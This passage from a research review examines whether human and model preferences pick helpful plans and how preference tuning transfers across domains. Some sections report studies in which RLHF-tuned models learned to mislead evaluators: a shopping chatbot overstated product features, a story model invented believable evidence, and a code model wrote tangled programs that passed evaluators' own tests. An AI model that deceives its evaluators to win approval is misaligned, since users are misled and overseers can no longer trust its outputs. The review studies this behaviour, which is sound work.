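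In each round, the user read the question and both plans, then picked the plan that seemed more likely to lead quickly to a correct answer, or called a tie. The website then assigned one of the two plans at random, regardless of the user's choice, and revealed it one step at a time. Users had a calculator for maths, a web search for trivia, and 180 seconds to finish. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions. A third of the users skipped the comparison and did about as well as the others, so comparing plans first doesn't seem to have affected performance.

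No user could try both plans for the same question, because the first attempt would reveal the answer. A plan could therefore look good just because stronger users happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items from the same results. Here, an item is a question together with one of its plans. The chance that user $j$ answers item $i$ correctly on the first try is

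$$P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the user's skill, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, $\gamma_i$ measures how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When $\gamma_i = 1$, a user with a skill of 0.5 succeeds 62% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 38% of the time on an item of difficulty 1.

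For correct answers, the model also takes speed into account. The expected logarithm of the time taken is

$$\mu_0 + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $\mu_0$ is a baseline, so harder items take longer and skilled users are faster. The full model rescales $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ separately for accuracy and time. The more helpful of two plans is the one with the lower difficulty. Both items contain the same question, so any difference in difficulty comes from the plans. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same overall conclusion.

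### How often each signal picked the more helpful plan

Besides the users' votes, Balepur and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge and six reward models that had scored well on a standard benchmark. They also had an agent built on GPT-4o carry out the plans, to see whether the same plans helped both the agent and people.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
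| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's results | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Guessing would pick the more helpful plan 50% of the time. With 150 questions per subject, the figure for each subject has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Across both subjects, users preferred the more helpful plan 53.8% of the time, which is still within the range that guessing could produce.

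If training produced a planner that always wrote whichever of two plans most users preferred, it would have a 75% win rate against a planner that chose between the same two plans at random. This assumes that a majority vote decides each contest and that identical plans count as half a win. The first planner would write the more helpful plan only 54% of the time.

In trivia, the reward models matched users' preferences 60–66% of the time, well above their success at finding helpful plans. In maths the two rates were close, averaging 58% for preferences and 56% for helpfulness. The reward models did worst at choosing plans for the GPT-4o agent, picking the more helpful plan only 35–43% of the time, so reversing their choices would have helped the agent more. This result is more relevant to a planner like the flood planner, because software carries out its plans.

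The 54% figure probably understates how well people can judge plans. Users carried out each plan only about eight times, so luck must have decided which plan counted as more helpful in some of the closer pairs. Such errors pull every signal's accuracy toward 50%, but they can't fully explain the 54% figure, since the agent's results matched the same labels 62.7% of the time in trivia.

Differences in taste could also have hidden good judgment, if some users do better with short plans, others do better with detailed ones, and each user knows which kind suits them. In that case, users should have done better when they were randomly assigned the plan they had picked. Balepur and colleagues compared users' accuracy and speed with the plan they had picked and with the other plan, and rarely found a difference. This test is the stronger evidence because it compares each user's choice with that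 user's results and doesn't depend on the noisy labels.

### What makes a plan look good

Users favoured plans with fewer and shorter steps. In trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question, and in maths they favoured plans with less varied wording, possibly because repetition looks orderly. Balepur and colleagues used five such surface features, including readability, to predict users' preferences. The features explained 12% of the variation in maths and 14% in trivia. For the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models, the figures were 37% and 58%, so the models' preferences depended more on surface features than users' did.

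The same features explained none of the variation in how much plans helped users in maths, and 5% of it in trivia. Brevity was a partly reliable cue in trivia, where plans with fewer and shorter steps helped.

Most users preferred the less successful of two plans for a maths question, which asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game. The plan they preferred used totals for all 15 games. It subtracted 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers, leaving 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, which is 3 per game. The other plan first divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracted 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Balepur and colleagues attribute the preference to the familiar advice to add up before dividing. Only 30% of those who used the preferred plan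 were right on the first try, compared with 100% of those who used the other plan.

Both plans are mathematically sound, as was typical. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts on unhelpful plans and found that most failed because people or the agent carried out a valid step badly. A validator that checked only whether the steps were correct would have passed many of these plans. Other flaws appeared only when someone used the plan. For the Auckland Aces question, users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one user tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time.

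People also favour short plans when more is at stake than a trivia score. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asked people to choose among plans for limiting the damage after a software agent had caused harm. They were more likely to choose fast, focused plans and less likely to choose comprehensive ones. A plan's likelihood of success had no measurable effect on their choices. A preference like this would count against the plan with the uncertainty check and the fallback route in the earlier flood example.

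### Limits of the experiment

Planorama's users were students and members of online forums, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge. The tasks took three minutes at most, far less than an evacuation or a course of treatment. The researchers had also checked the plans by hand, so users mostly chose between two reasonable options. People can spot a plainly bad plan, since only seven users failed the attention checks, some of which paired a normal plan with an obviously incorrect one. Preference tuning could therefore still teach a planner to avoid gross errors, even if it can't teach the planner to choose between two competent plans.

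Studies of software agents suggest that a judgment of the plan might also fail to predict the result because agents often drift from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the agents completed the planned steps in order in only 12–68% of runs, and did so less often when the plans were longer. In *The Default Trap* (2026), supplied plans usually had a strong effect on what information agents looked up first, but their effect on success ranged from a drop of 19.4 percentage points to a gain of 8.3 compared with having no plan.

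Plans that look better sometimes give better results. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) compared three versions of a question-answering system on 200 queries. The version that followed human-annotated plans had a win rate of 58.7%, against 42.8% for a version with no plan and 33.3% for one that followed model-written plans. The human-annotated plans had also scored higher on a detailed rubric that covered, among other things, tool use and the dependencies between steps. A language model judged the final answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have served people. Still, it suggests that scoring plans on specific criteria can identify the better ones when the difference in quality is large.

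### Judging before and after the outcome

Balepur and colleagues didn't train a model on their data, so Planorama can't show what preference tuning would do with such votes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained models on both first impressions and judgments made in hindsight, although the models gave shopping advice rather than plans. A larger language model played customers who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot which products met it. The larger model also compared pairs of these conversations. In one version it judged them as soon as the customer had decided whether to buy, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

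The researchers then tested the two chatbots, both Llama 3 8B models tuned with DPO, on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with the chatbot tuned on first impressions (3.74 out of 5) and the one tuned on hindsight (3.69). Once they knew whether the product met the requirement, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

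Liang and colleagues also scored the customers' purchases. A product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Customers of the first chatbot averaged −0.16, worse than if they had bought nothing, and customers of the second averaged 0.43. Models tuned on first impressions had learned to overstate what the products could do, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

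Such claims were hard to catch in this scenario because the customer couldn't see the product's features. The training judgments also didn't come from real people. But both chatbots used the same algorithm and starting model, so the difference came from when the judge gave its verdict. For a flood planner, the equivalent would be to run both plans in a simulator and show labellers the results before they choose.

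### Answers that persuade without being right

If training rewards approval, a model might learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge whether outputs from before and after training were correct. For the stories, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

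Wen and colleagues used three training signals. The first was a reward model trained on general preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The second was a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers about stories. The third rewarded the programming model for passing two easy tests, which is an incomplete verifiable reward and not RLHF in the strict sense.

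| Training signal | Change in approval | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference data | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with general preference data. The trained story model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the earlier outputs, which suggests they weren't careless with it.

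In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut off each story after a few hundred words. In 86–88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, the text before the cut was not enough to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

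Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general preference data, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, and the change of model or prompt also played a part. The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

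Wen and colleagues defended their design in a response published with the LessWrong version of the critique. They pointed out that common training software truncates text in the same way, and said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The original measurements still show that real people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training, but they don't show that RLHF does this under ordinary conditions. Together, the two sets of results suggest that much depends on whether the judge can check the facts. Training on a judge's scores may improve accuracy if the judge can check them, but otherwise the scores mostly reward plausibility. A general labeller comparing two flood plans is closer to a judge who can't check the facts.

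### Whether experts judge plans better

Specialists can check more of a plan than lay people, so their preferences ought to be a better guide to what works, but there is little direct evidence that they are. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared expert and lay ratings of advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Experts had rated 22 of the answers as perfect, but lay participants did not find those answers significantly more actionable than the rest. The participants may have missed what made the answers good, or the experts may have overlooked how hard they were to follow. The comparison is small and covers perceptions of the advice, not its results.

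Experts also disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed on the better report only 58% of the time. By the formula for expert disagreement given earlier, this corresponds to a typical split of about 70 to 30, so no judge could expect to match a randomly chosen expert more than about 70% of the time. A language-model judge matched 68% of the time, though with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

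Experts' preferences can also differ from what is accurate, as clinicians' preferences did at a fertility clinic. This matters for developers who train reward models on experts' judgments. In a version of Planorama for emergency planning, emergency managers and lay people would choose between the same pairs of plans, and every plan would then be run many times in a simulator. This would show whether the managers' choices predict results any better than those of Planorama's users, who achieved 54%.

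## Whether tuning in one domain carries over to another

Emergency managers' judgments are scarce, so a developer would probably tune a planner on plentiful judgments about other subjects and hope that the benefit carries over. When some researchers tuned models on preferences in one subject and checked how well a judge liked their answers in another, the benefit often carried over in part. Results were much worse when others trained planners with a plan validator and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A small model that solved about 80% of problems in familiar domains solved none in two new ones.

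### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos and colleagues tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, in one domain and tested them in another. In one test, they tuned the models on 92,000 pairs of summaries of informal Reddit posts, with a human preference for each pair, then had them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Scores are win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

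The five tuning methods were DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and penalises the other one in the same step. PPO and GRPO both used a reward model here. The scores for Llama were:

| Training | Reddit (source) | News (target) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
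| Fine-tuning on Reddit, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit and news, then DPO on Reddit | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic news summaries, then DPO on synthetic pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |

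Karouzos and colleagues focus on the generalisation gap, which is the score on the source domain (Reddit) minus the score on the target domain (news). The gap is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO, and they conclude that DPO specialises too much in its source domain while GRPO avoids this. On the news articles, however, DPO, PPO and GRPO finished within two points of one another, and all three gained at least 22 points over the fine-tuned model they started from. A developer who cared only about news would therefore have little reason to prefer one of the three. DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit. PPO scored higher on news than on Reddit because it lost 15 points on Reddit, which they attribute partly to the method's known instability.

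The OLMo results also show why the gap is a poor guide. After fine-tuning on Reddit alone, DPO left OLMo at 40.7% on Reddit and 41.7% on news, so the gap was small but the model had barely improved. When the fine-tuning also included news, the same DPO step produced 87.8% and 66.9%. The gap grew to 21 points, but the model became much better at the target task.

These gains on news fit an earlier finding. Kirk and colleagues, whose evaluation methods Karouzos and colleagues adopted, reported in 2024 that RLHF carried over to new inputs better than supervised fine-tuning, especially when they differed a lot from the training data. They also found that RLHF made a model's outputs much less varied.

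Human-written examples from the target domain helped too. Adding news summaries to the fine-tuning data raised the news score after DPO from 58.1% to 68.5%, even though all the preferences came from Reddit. The equivalent for a flood planner would be to fine-tune it on emergency managers' plans first and then tune it on general preferences. The order of fine-tuning also mattered, with a news score of 56.4% when news came before Reddit and 35.2% when it came after.

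### Why synthetic answers helped most

The highest news scores came from training data that contained no human preferences. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than the one being tuned, to summarise the news articles. They labelled each of its summaries as preferred and the original human-written summary as rejected, without comparing the two. They then trained the smaller model to imitate the preferred summaries, and in some versions also preference-tuned it on the pairs.

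Imitating the larger model's examples, without DPO, produced the best result for news, 83.4%. Adding DPO lowered it to 78.5%, so most of the improvement came from the examples.

The test's scoring also favoured this approach. It compared the model's summaries with human-written ones, the kind of text the training data had marked as losing. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's answer over the human one 96.5% of the time for news. A small model that closely copied the larger one was bound to do well with that judge.

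For a flood planner, the human-written reference could be an emergency manager's plan. This recipe would treat that plan as the rejected answer and train the planner to imitate a larger model, so the win rate could rise while agreement with experts fell.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the larger model's quality or from the match in subject. They had the larger model write summaries of Reddit posts and fine-tuned Llama on those instead. Llama then scored 44.2% on news, 8 points higher than with the original Reddit summaries but 39 points lower than with synthetic news summaries. They conclude that the match in subject explains most of the benefit.

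A match in subject doesn't explain why the model that learned from synthetic news summaries scored 95.7% on Reddit, while the model that learned from synthetic Reddit summaries scored only 72.4% there. Nor does the amount of data, because a tenth of the synthetic news data gave almost the same scores, 92.8% on Reddit and 83.7% on news. The news articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts, so the model may have learned from them a fuller style of summary that GPT-5-nano rates higher in any domain.

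### What the synthetic answers cost in variety

To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues had each model write $K = 16$ summaries of the same article and converted each summary into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between these vectors:

$$1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A score of 0 means that all the summaries have the same meaning. Llama scored 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, and 0.07 after DPO on synthetic news summaries. PPO and GRPO kept more variety on the synthetic data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25.

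After DPO on the synthetic pairs, the model's summaries of different articles also became alike. Its summaries of articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football all began "The article discusses" and then described what the author argued or advised.

Karouzos and colleagues consider the method suitable for tasks that need high reliability, but warn that in high-stakes fields it risks producing confident text that imitates the field's style without a factual basis. The warning seems more relevant to emergency planning. Consistency is useful when the plan is right, but a planner that nearly always writes the same kind of plan gives an emergency manager few real alternatives.

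### Small and reversed gaps

Another test moved from engineering questions to cooking questions on Reddit. Llama scored 61.4% on cooking before any tuning. After DPO on the engineering preferences, it scored 61.5% on cooking and 60.7% on engineering, so the tuning had almost no effect on its cooking score.

GRPO's gap in this test was reversed, at −7.1 points, but most of it existed before training: the untrained model already scored 6.8 points higher on cooking. The human answers the model had to beat also differed between the two subjects, so the same score doesn't represent the same quality in both.

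The judge, GPT-5-nano, also missed some differences between answers. One cook asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey served any purpose. The model tuned only on engineering preferences gave an answer about how they keep fat from smoking and flaring up, while a model also trained on cooking answers gave one about stock and gravy. The judge tended to accept either kind of answer as helpful.

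Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the test, instructing the judge to reward a professional culinary manner and mark down scientific jargon. The DPO model tuned only on engineering lost 3.8 points, and the one trained on synthetic cooking answers gained 3.5. This shows that the judge's instructions affect how large a domain shift appears. The judge was also told to look for accurate information, but a language model rather than a cook still had to decide what was accurate. One model trained on cooking answers used the vocabulary of French cuisine and then advised leaving the vegetables in the oven "because they will burn to a crisp".

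The last test measured whether tuning on requests about cybercrime carried over to requests about violence and physical harm. An OpenAI moderation model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The model tuned using GRPO and a reward model trained on the cybercrime preferences scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. The gap is small because the model had learned little about refusing either kind of request.

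Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their supervised fine-tuning results that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not carry over to requests involving violence. KTO gave a different result on OLMo, raising the cybercrime score from 35.9% to 74.5% and the violence score from 48.2% to 76.5%. When the model did learn to refuse cybercrime requests, much of the benefit carried over to violence.

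Each test covered only one direction of transfer, and the models were small by current standards.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

In RLHF, a planner can only be as good in a new domain as the reward model that scores it there. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models trained on a weaker judge's labels perform on unfamiliar preference data. This resembles lay people supervising a system that knows more than they do.

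Le and colleagues used six preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They split a dataset in two, trained a small reward model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on the original labels in one half, and used it to label the other half. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student only on the small model's labels. They tested both models on the same dataset and on the other two with the same broad aim.

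With the standard training method, the student outperformed its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, though its lead varied a lot. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons made by AI, outperformed its teacher by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 5.8 on one unfamiliar dataset and 0.6 on another.

Le and colleagues also compared the student with a ceiling set by strong models trained on the original labels, because a student can beat a weak teacher and still judge poorly. The student fell short of this ceiling by an average of 1.0 point on its home dataset and 6.4 points on unfamiliar ones. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 remained even when a strong model was trained on the home dataset's original labels, so better labels from the same source would have recovered little of the loss.

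Le and colleagues suspected that training pulled the student's internal representations toward quirks of the home dataset. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$. For each answer, it adds

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the number of word-pieces in the answer, $h_t$ is the student's internal state at word-piece $t$, a list of $d$ numbers, and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding state in a frozen copy of the model from before training. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the penalty holds the student in place. The penalty in RLHF limits changes in what a model writes, whereas this one limits changes in how it represents what it reads.

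ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5, but it did not work everywhere. A Qwen student trained on one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, was 2.6 points less accurate than its weak teacher on another, from Anthropic.

All of these datasets concern the helpfulness or harmlessness of a chatbot's answers, yet moving between them still lowered scores by several points. The questions, the style of the answers and the labelling rules all changed at once, so the study can't separate their effects. Moving to flood planning would also change the knowledge required.

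Reward models also struggle when the subject stays the same but the reader's needs change. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this by having language models write four answers to each question in different styles, then write versions of the question that each suited only one answer. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model with this weakness might give a planner a high score for an explanation written for the public, even when its user is a duty officer.

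Wu and Choudhury are more hopeful about transfer. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, they start from the idea that human preferences express concepts that apply in any domain. Their method trains a reward model on source-domain preferences while reducing the differences between how the model represents the source and target domains. The approach seems reasonable for qualities such as clarity but less promising for technical soundness, because preferences about everyday answers contain no information about how deep a flooded road can be before an ambulance stalls.

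### Planning in unfamiliar domains

A plan validator ignores style, so training against one might teach planning skills that apply in any domain. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, using problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain lists the available actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. In the Ferry domain, for example, a boat carries cars between locations. A problem adds a starting situation and a goal. The validator, a program called VAL, checks whether every action in a plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

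The researchers generated 40,000 problems from ten domains, solved them with a conventional planning program, and used most of them to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B. After three passes through the data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains.

In another version, they fine-tuned the model for only one pass, which gave a success rate of 51.9%, and then switched to GRPO with VAL's verdict as the reward. A valid plan that reached the goal earned 1, and a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1. An action whose conditions were not met earned −0.1, and a plan that VAL could not read earned 0. Success rose to about 80% halfway through this stage and was 78.1% in the final test, so this reward clearly improved the model's planning in familiar domains.

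Belcamino and colleagues then tested every version of the model on 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains it had not been trained on. No version solved any of them.

The failed plans followed PDDL's syntax, gave each action the right kinds of input and seldom violated an action's conditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. A flood planner with this fault would connect its tools correctly but never produce a road speed. The reward of 0.1 for plans that ran without reaching the goal can't be the main cause, because the model trained only by imitation failed in the same way.

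Changes in wording and format also lowered the model's performance in familiar domains. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols and trained the model on those, average success fell to 71.4%, and success in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0%. Removing step numbers and brackets from the plans lowered the average to 72.2%. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, it lowered success from 90% to 4%.

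Some of these swings may have other causes. In Blocksworld, the original model scored 96%, 50% and 90% after its first, second and third passes through the data, even though the format did not change. Each version was trained only once, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single domains.

The complete failure in Rover and Briefcase is too consistent to be chance, but the evidence comes from two domains and one very small model. Belcamino and colleagues point out that ten training domains may be too few for general planning skill to develop, and that a larger model might do better.

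### SafeGen-LLM's test on familiar domains

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite in *SafeGen-LLM*. They report that their planners generalise to new safety properties across domains, with success rates of 78–100%. They added safety rules to each of four domains. In Blocksworld, for example, some blocks had to be in place before others, and in Ferry the boat could never carry too many cars.

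For each domain, they used 500 problems for supervised fine-tuning and 500 for GRPO. VAL sorted the planner's attempts into five categories, from worst to best: unreadable plans, broken safety rules, unmet conditions for an action, missed goals and successes. Each of the three middle categories has its own range of rewards, from $r_k^-$ to $r_k^+$, and a plan's progress $\rho$ determines its place in that range:

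$$r = r_k^- + (r_k^+ - r_k^-)\,\rho$$

If a plan breaks a rule or a condition, $\rho$ is the step where it first does so divided by the number of steps in a reference solution. If the reference has eight steps, a plan that breaks a safety rule at step 6 has $\rho = 0.75$ and one that breaks it at step 2 has $\rho = 0.25$. Both score lower than any plan that follows the safety rules.

Training with this reward did not make the planner overly cautious, although the reward also scores a plan that does nothing useful above one that breaks a safety rule at the last step. After training, at most 4% of plans in any domain failed only because they missed the goal.

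GRPO raised average success from 87% to 95.5% for Qwen3-14B and from 72% to 85.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It also cut safety violations from 4% of plans to 0.5% for Qwen and from 6.5% to 2% for Llama. With 50 test problems per domain, small differences could be due to chance.

The two studies disagree much less than they seem to, because they use "cross-domain" differently. Fan and colleagues trained their models on all four domains and tested them on new problems from the same four. The starting situations and goals were new, but the domains and their kinds of safety rule were not. Their paper's conclusion uses a narrower description, saying that the method generalises to unseen problems "across a set of training domains". The fair comparison is therefore with Belcamino and colleagues' results in familiar domains. Three domains appear in both studies:

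| Domain | Belcamino and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Fan and colleagues, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 92% | 88% | 78% |
| Ferry | 92% | 96% | 88% |
| Spanner | 99% | 100% | 94% |
| Rover (absent from training) | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Briefcase (absent from training) | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

All of these models finished their training with GRPO and a reward based on VAL. Fan and colleagues' problems included safety rules, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The results show that training with a validator works well on new problems in familiar domains, but SafeGen-LLM provides no evidence about unfamiliar domains.

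Fan and colleagues did test one real change, which was how the request was written. Their Qwen planner had trained only on PDDL, but it solved 84% of problems described in ordinary language, compared with 95.5% in PDDL. Safety violations rose from 0.5% to 4% overall, and from 0% to 8% in Blocksworld. A duty officer writes in ordinary language, so a planner that has learned safety rules in a formal notation should also be tested on ordinary-language requests.

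Checking a planner's output does not make up for a lack of training in the domain. Fan and colleagues connected their planners to SafePilot, a system that finds errors in a plan and prompts the model to try again. With SafePilot but no domain training, Qwen3-14B solved 50% of problems in Blocksworld and Grippers but none in Ferry or Spanner. The trained version solved 97.5% overall and rarely needed another attempt.

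Larger models may not need this kind of training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld and all 48 Grippers problems in a set that Fan and colleagues had made hard enough that conventional planning programs often failed. These domains are common in planning research, so GPT-5.2's training data probably included similar problems. Even so, its results are a reason not to assume that every language model would fail in Rover and Briefcase as Qwen3-1.7B did.

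### From general preferences to emergency decisions

None of these studies tuned a model on general preference data and then measured its agreement with emergency experts. Karouzos and colleagues measured what a language model preferred. Le and colleagues measured how well reward models predicted the labels in existing datasets. Both Belcamino and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used a program that checks formal rules, and neither group used human preferences in training.

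To isolate the effect of general preference tuning, researchers would need to test the same planner before and after tuning, on cases that emergency managers had already decided. Comparing an already tuned chatbot with a group of experts can't isolate that effect.

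## General-purpose models compared with emergency experts

Released chatbots have already gone through general preference tuning, so their agreement with emergency experts reflects the combined effect of all their training. In tests of disaster planning and chemical incidents, the best models scored roughly 50–75%. Medical triage allows a more precise comparison because doctors have set the correct urgency level for many test cases. Several models rated the sickest patients as less urgent than the doctors did.

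### Planning with 26 disaster tools

DisasterBench, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, comes closest to the flood planner's job. Experts first mapped which tools can pass their output to which others. The map has 81 links and covers comparing images from before and after a disaster, reconstructing poor images, detecting people and objects in bad weather, and modelling floods. Chen and colleagues used routes through this map as reference plans. For each plan, GPT-4o then wrote a request as a disaster manager might phrase it, without naming tools or hinting at the number of steps. Of the 233 tasks, 35 need one tool, 166 need a chain of tools, and 32 need a branching plan in which one tool's output feeds several others.

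The language model receives the request and descriptions of all 26 tools, but not the map. The first three tools in the flood chain turn rainfall data into predicted water depths. To use them, the language model must return a list in which step 0 runs the forecaster on the user's file, step 1 runs the converter on the output of step 0, and step 2 runs the flood model on the output of step 1. The list must also include each step's inputs, outputs and any earlier step it depends on. Under exact match, a list with even one wrong connection scores zero.

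Chen and colleagues prompted each model in five ways. With direct prompting, the model writes only the plan. With chain of thought, it reasons in words first. Tree of thought generates several candidate plans and has the model vote on them. RAP searches through partial plans and scores them as it goes. ReAct alternates between describing the current state and choosing the next tool. These are the exact-match scores for six of the 14 models, in percent:

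| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Tree of thought | RAP | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.2 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.5 | 63.1 | 58.4 | 50.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9 | 36.1 | 50.2 | 34.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.9 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 42.9 | 65.7 |
| Ministral-3B | 10.3 | 21.0 | 18.9 | 3.9 | 36.9 |
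| Average of all 14 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 54.3 |

Gemini scored highest, at 73.4%, and Ministral-3B lowest, at 3.9%. Chen and colleagues conclude that model capacity is the main bottleneck. The lowest scores fit that conclusion, but Qwen3.5-9B, with only 9 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.4's best score.

The smallest models did best with ReAct, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its step-by-step reasoning. But some of ReAct's advantage may come from the worked examples in its prompt. It had four, compared with two for chain of thought and none for direct prompting. One of the four was the rainfall chain described above.

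### Why wrong tools and wrong inputs come first

Wrong tools came first in about half of the faulty plans, partly because many of the 26 tools have similar descriptions. For example, there are separate tools for finding anomalies in forests and in cities. One tool detects objects in fog and another in low light, so a request about vehicles on a foggy night might seem to fit either.

The counting method also inflates the number of wrong tools, because Chen and colleagues checked each step's tool before its inputs. A step with both the wrong tool and the wrong inputs counts only as a wrong tool. An unnecessary step at the start of a plan counts the same way, because it pushes the later tools out of position.

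A planner has to choose the right inputs as well as the right tools. When Chen and colleagues gave a baseline every correct tool in the correct order but random inputs, it matched none of the reference plans. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted directly, chose the right sequence of tools in 60.9% of tasks but got the whole plan right in only 38.6%. For Gemini's best run, the figures were 82.4% and 73.4%.

Some wrong inputs reflect trouble writing the answer more than trouble planning. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57.9% when it wrote the plan directly and 36.1% when it reasoned first, and wrong inputs rose from a third of its failures to three quarters. Chen and colleagues then kept the same reasoning prompt but switched on a setting that forces the output into valid JSON, the structured format the test requires. This change in output format alone raised the score by 26 points, to 62.2%.

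The reference plans reflect experts' judgments about which tools fit together and whether each request matches its plan, not about what a county should do as floodwater rises. DisasterBench also provides little evidence about floods specifically, since only three of its 233 tasks use the tool that converts water depth to traffic speed.

### Chemical incidents and emergency rules

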